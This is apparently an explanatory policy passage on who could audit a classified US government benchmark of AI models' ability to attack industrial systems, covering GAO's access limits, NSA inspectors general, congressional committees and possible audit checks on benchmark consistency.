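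GAO offers 16 policy options for legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and industry to choose from. They include expanding AI testing environments and improving the sharing of information about threats. Several others concern AI tools that defenders use, such as requiring a person to approve consequential actions. None of the options assigns a shared benchmark to a particular owner, so Congress would have to do more than adopt them to get an industrial attack benchmark.

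### Who can audit a classified benchmark

GAO has staff with security clearances and can examine classified programmes. It would probably have little trouble reviewing the parts of the benchmark that belong to CISA and the Treasury, but the NSA's parts would be harder to review. GAO can sue most agencies for records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. A 2011 directive tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO in general but lets them withhold some sensitive intelligence. The NSA could argue that this exception covers tasks based on foreign attackers' plans.

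The NSA also has an inspector general, whom the Senate confirms. Inspectors general have better access than GAO, but the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. The congressional intelligence committees can demand briefings and withhold money, but they have few staff who could judge whether a task is good. The committees could ask a national laboratory or another cleared centre for technical help.

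Each of the other committees oversees only part of the arrangement. Hendrix (2026) reports in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* that the House subcommittee responsible for CISA held a hearing on AI security on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, and undertook to monitor how the agency carried out the order. The subcommittee can question CISA about consulting utilities, but different committees oversee the NSA. If the committees that oversee the three lead agencies jointly requested a GAO audit, it would not be limited to one department.

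Auditors could check whether each model had the same tools and number of attempts, whether officials changed the threshold after seeing a score, and whether any control engineer had reviewed the industrial tasks, if there are any. These checks would be useful even if auditors didn't judge every task. GAO often publishes unclassified versions of sensitive reports, and an unclassified version of this audit could state how many tasks involve control systems without describing them. Utilities would then know for the first time whether the government's benchmark covers plants like theirs.
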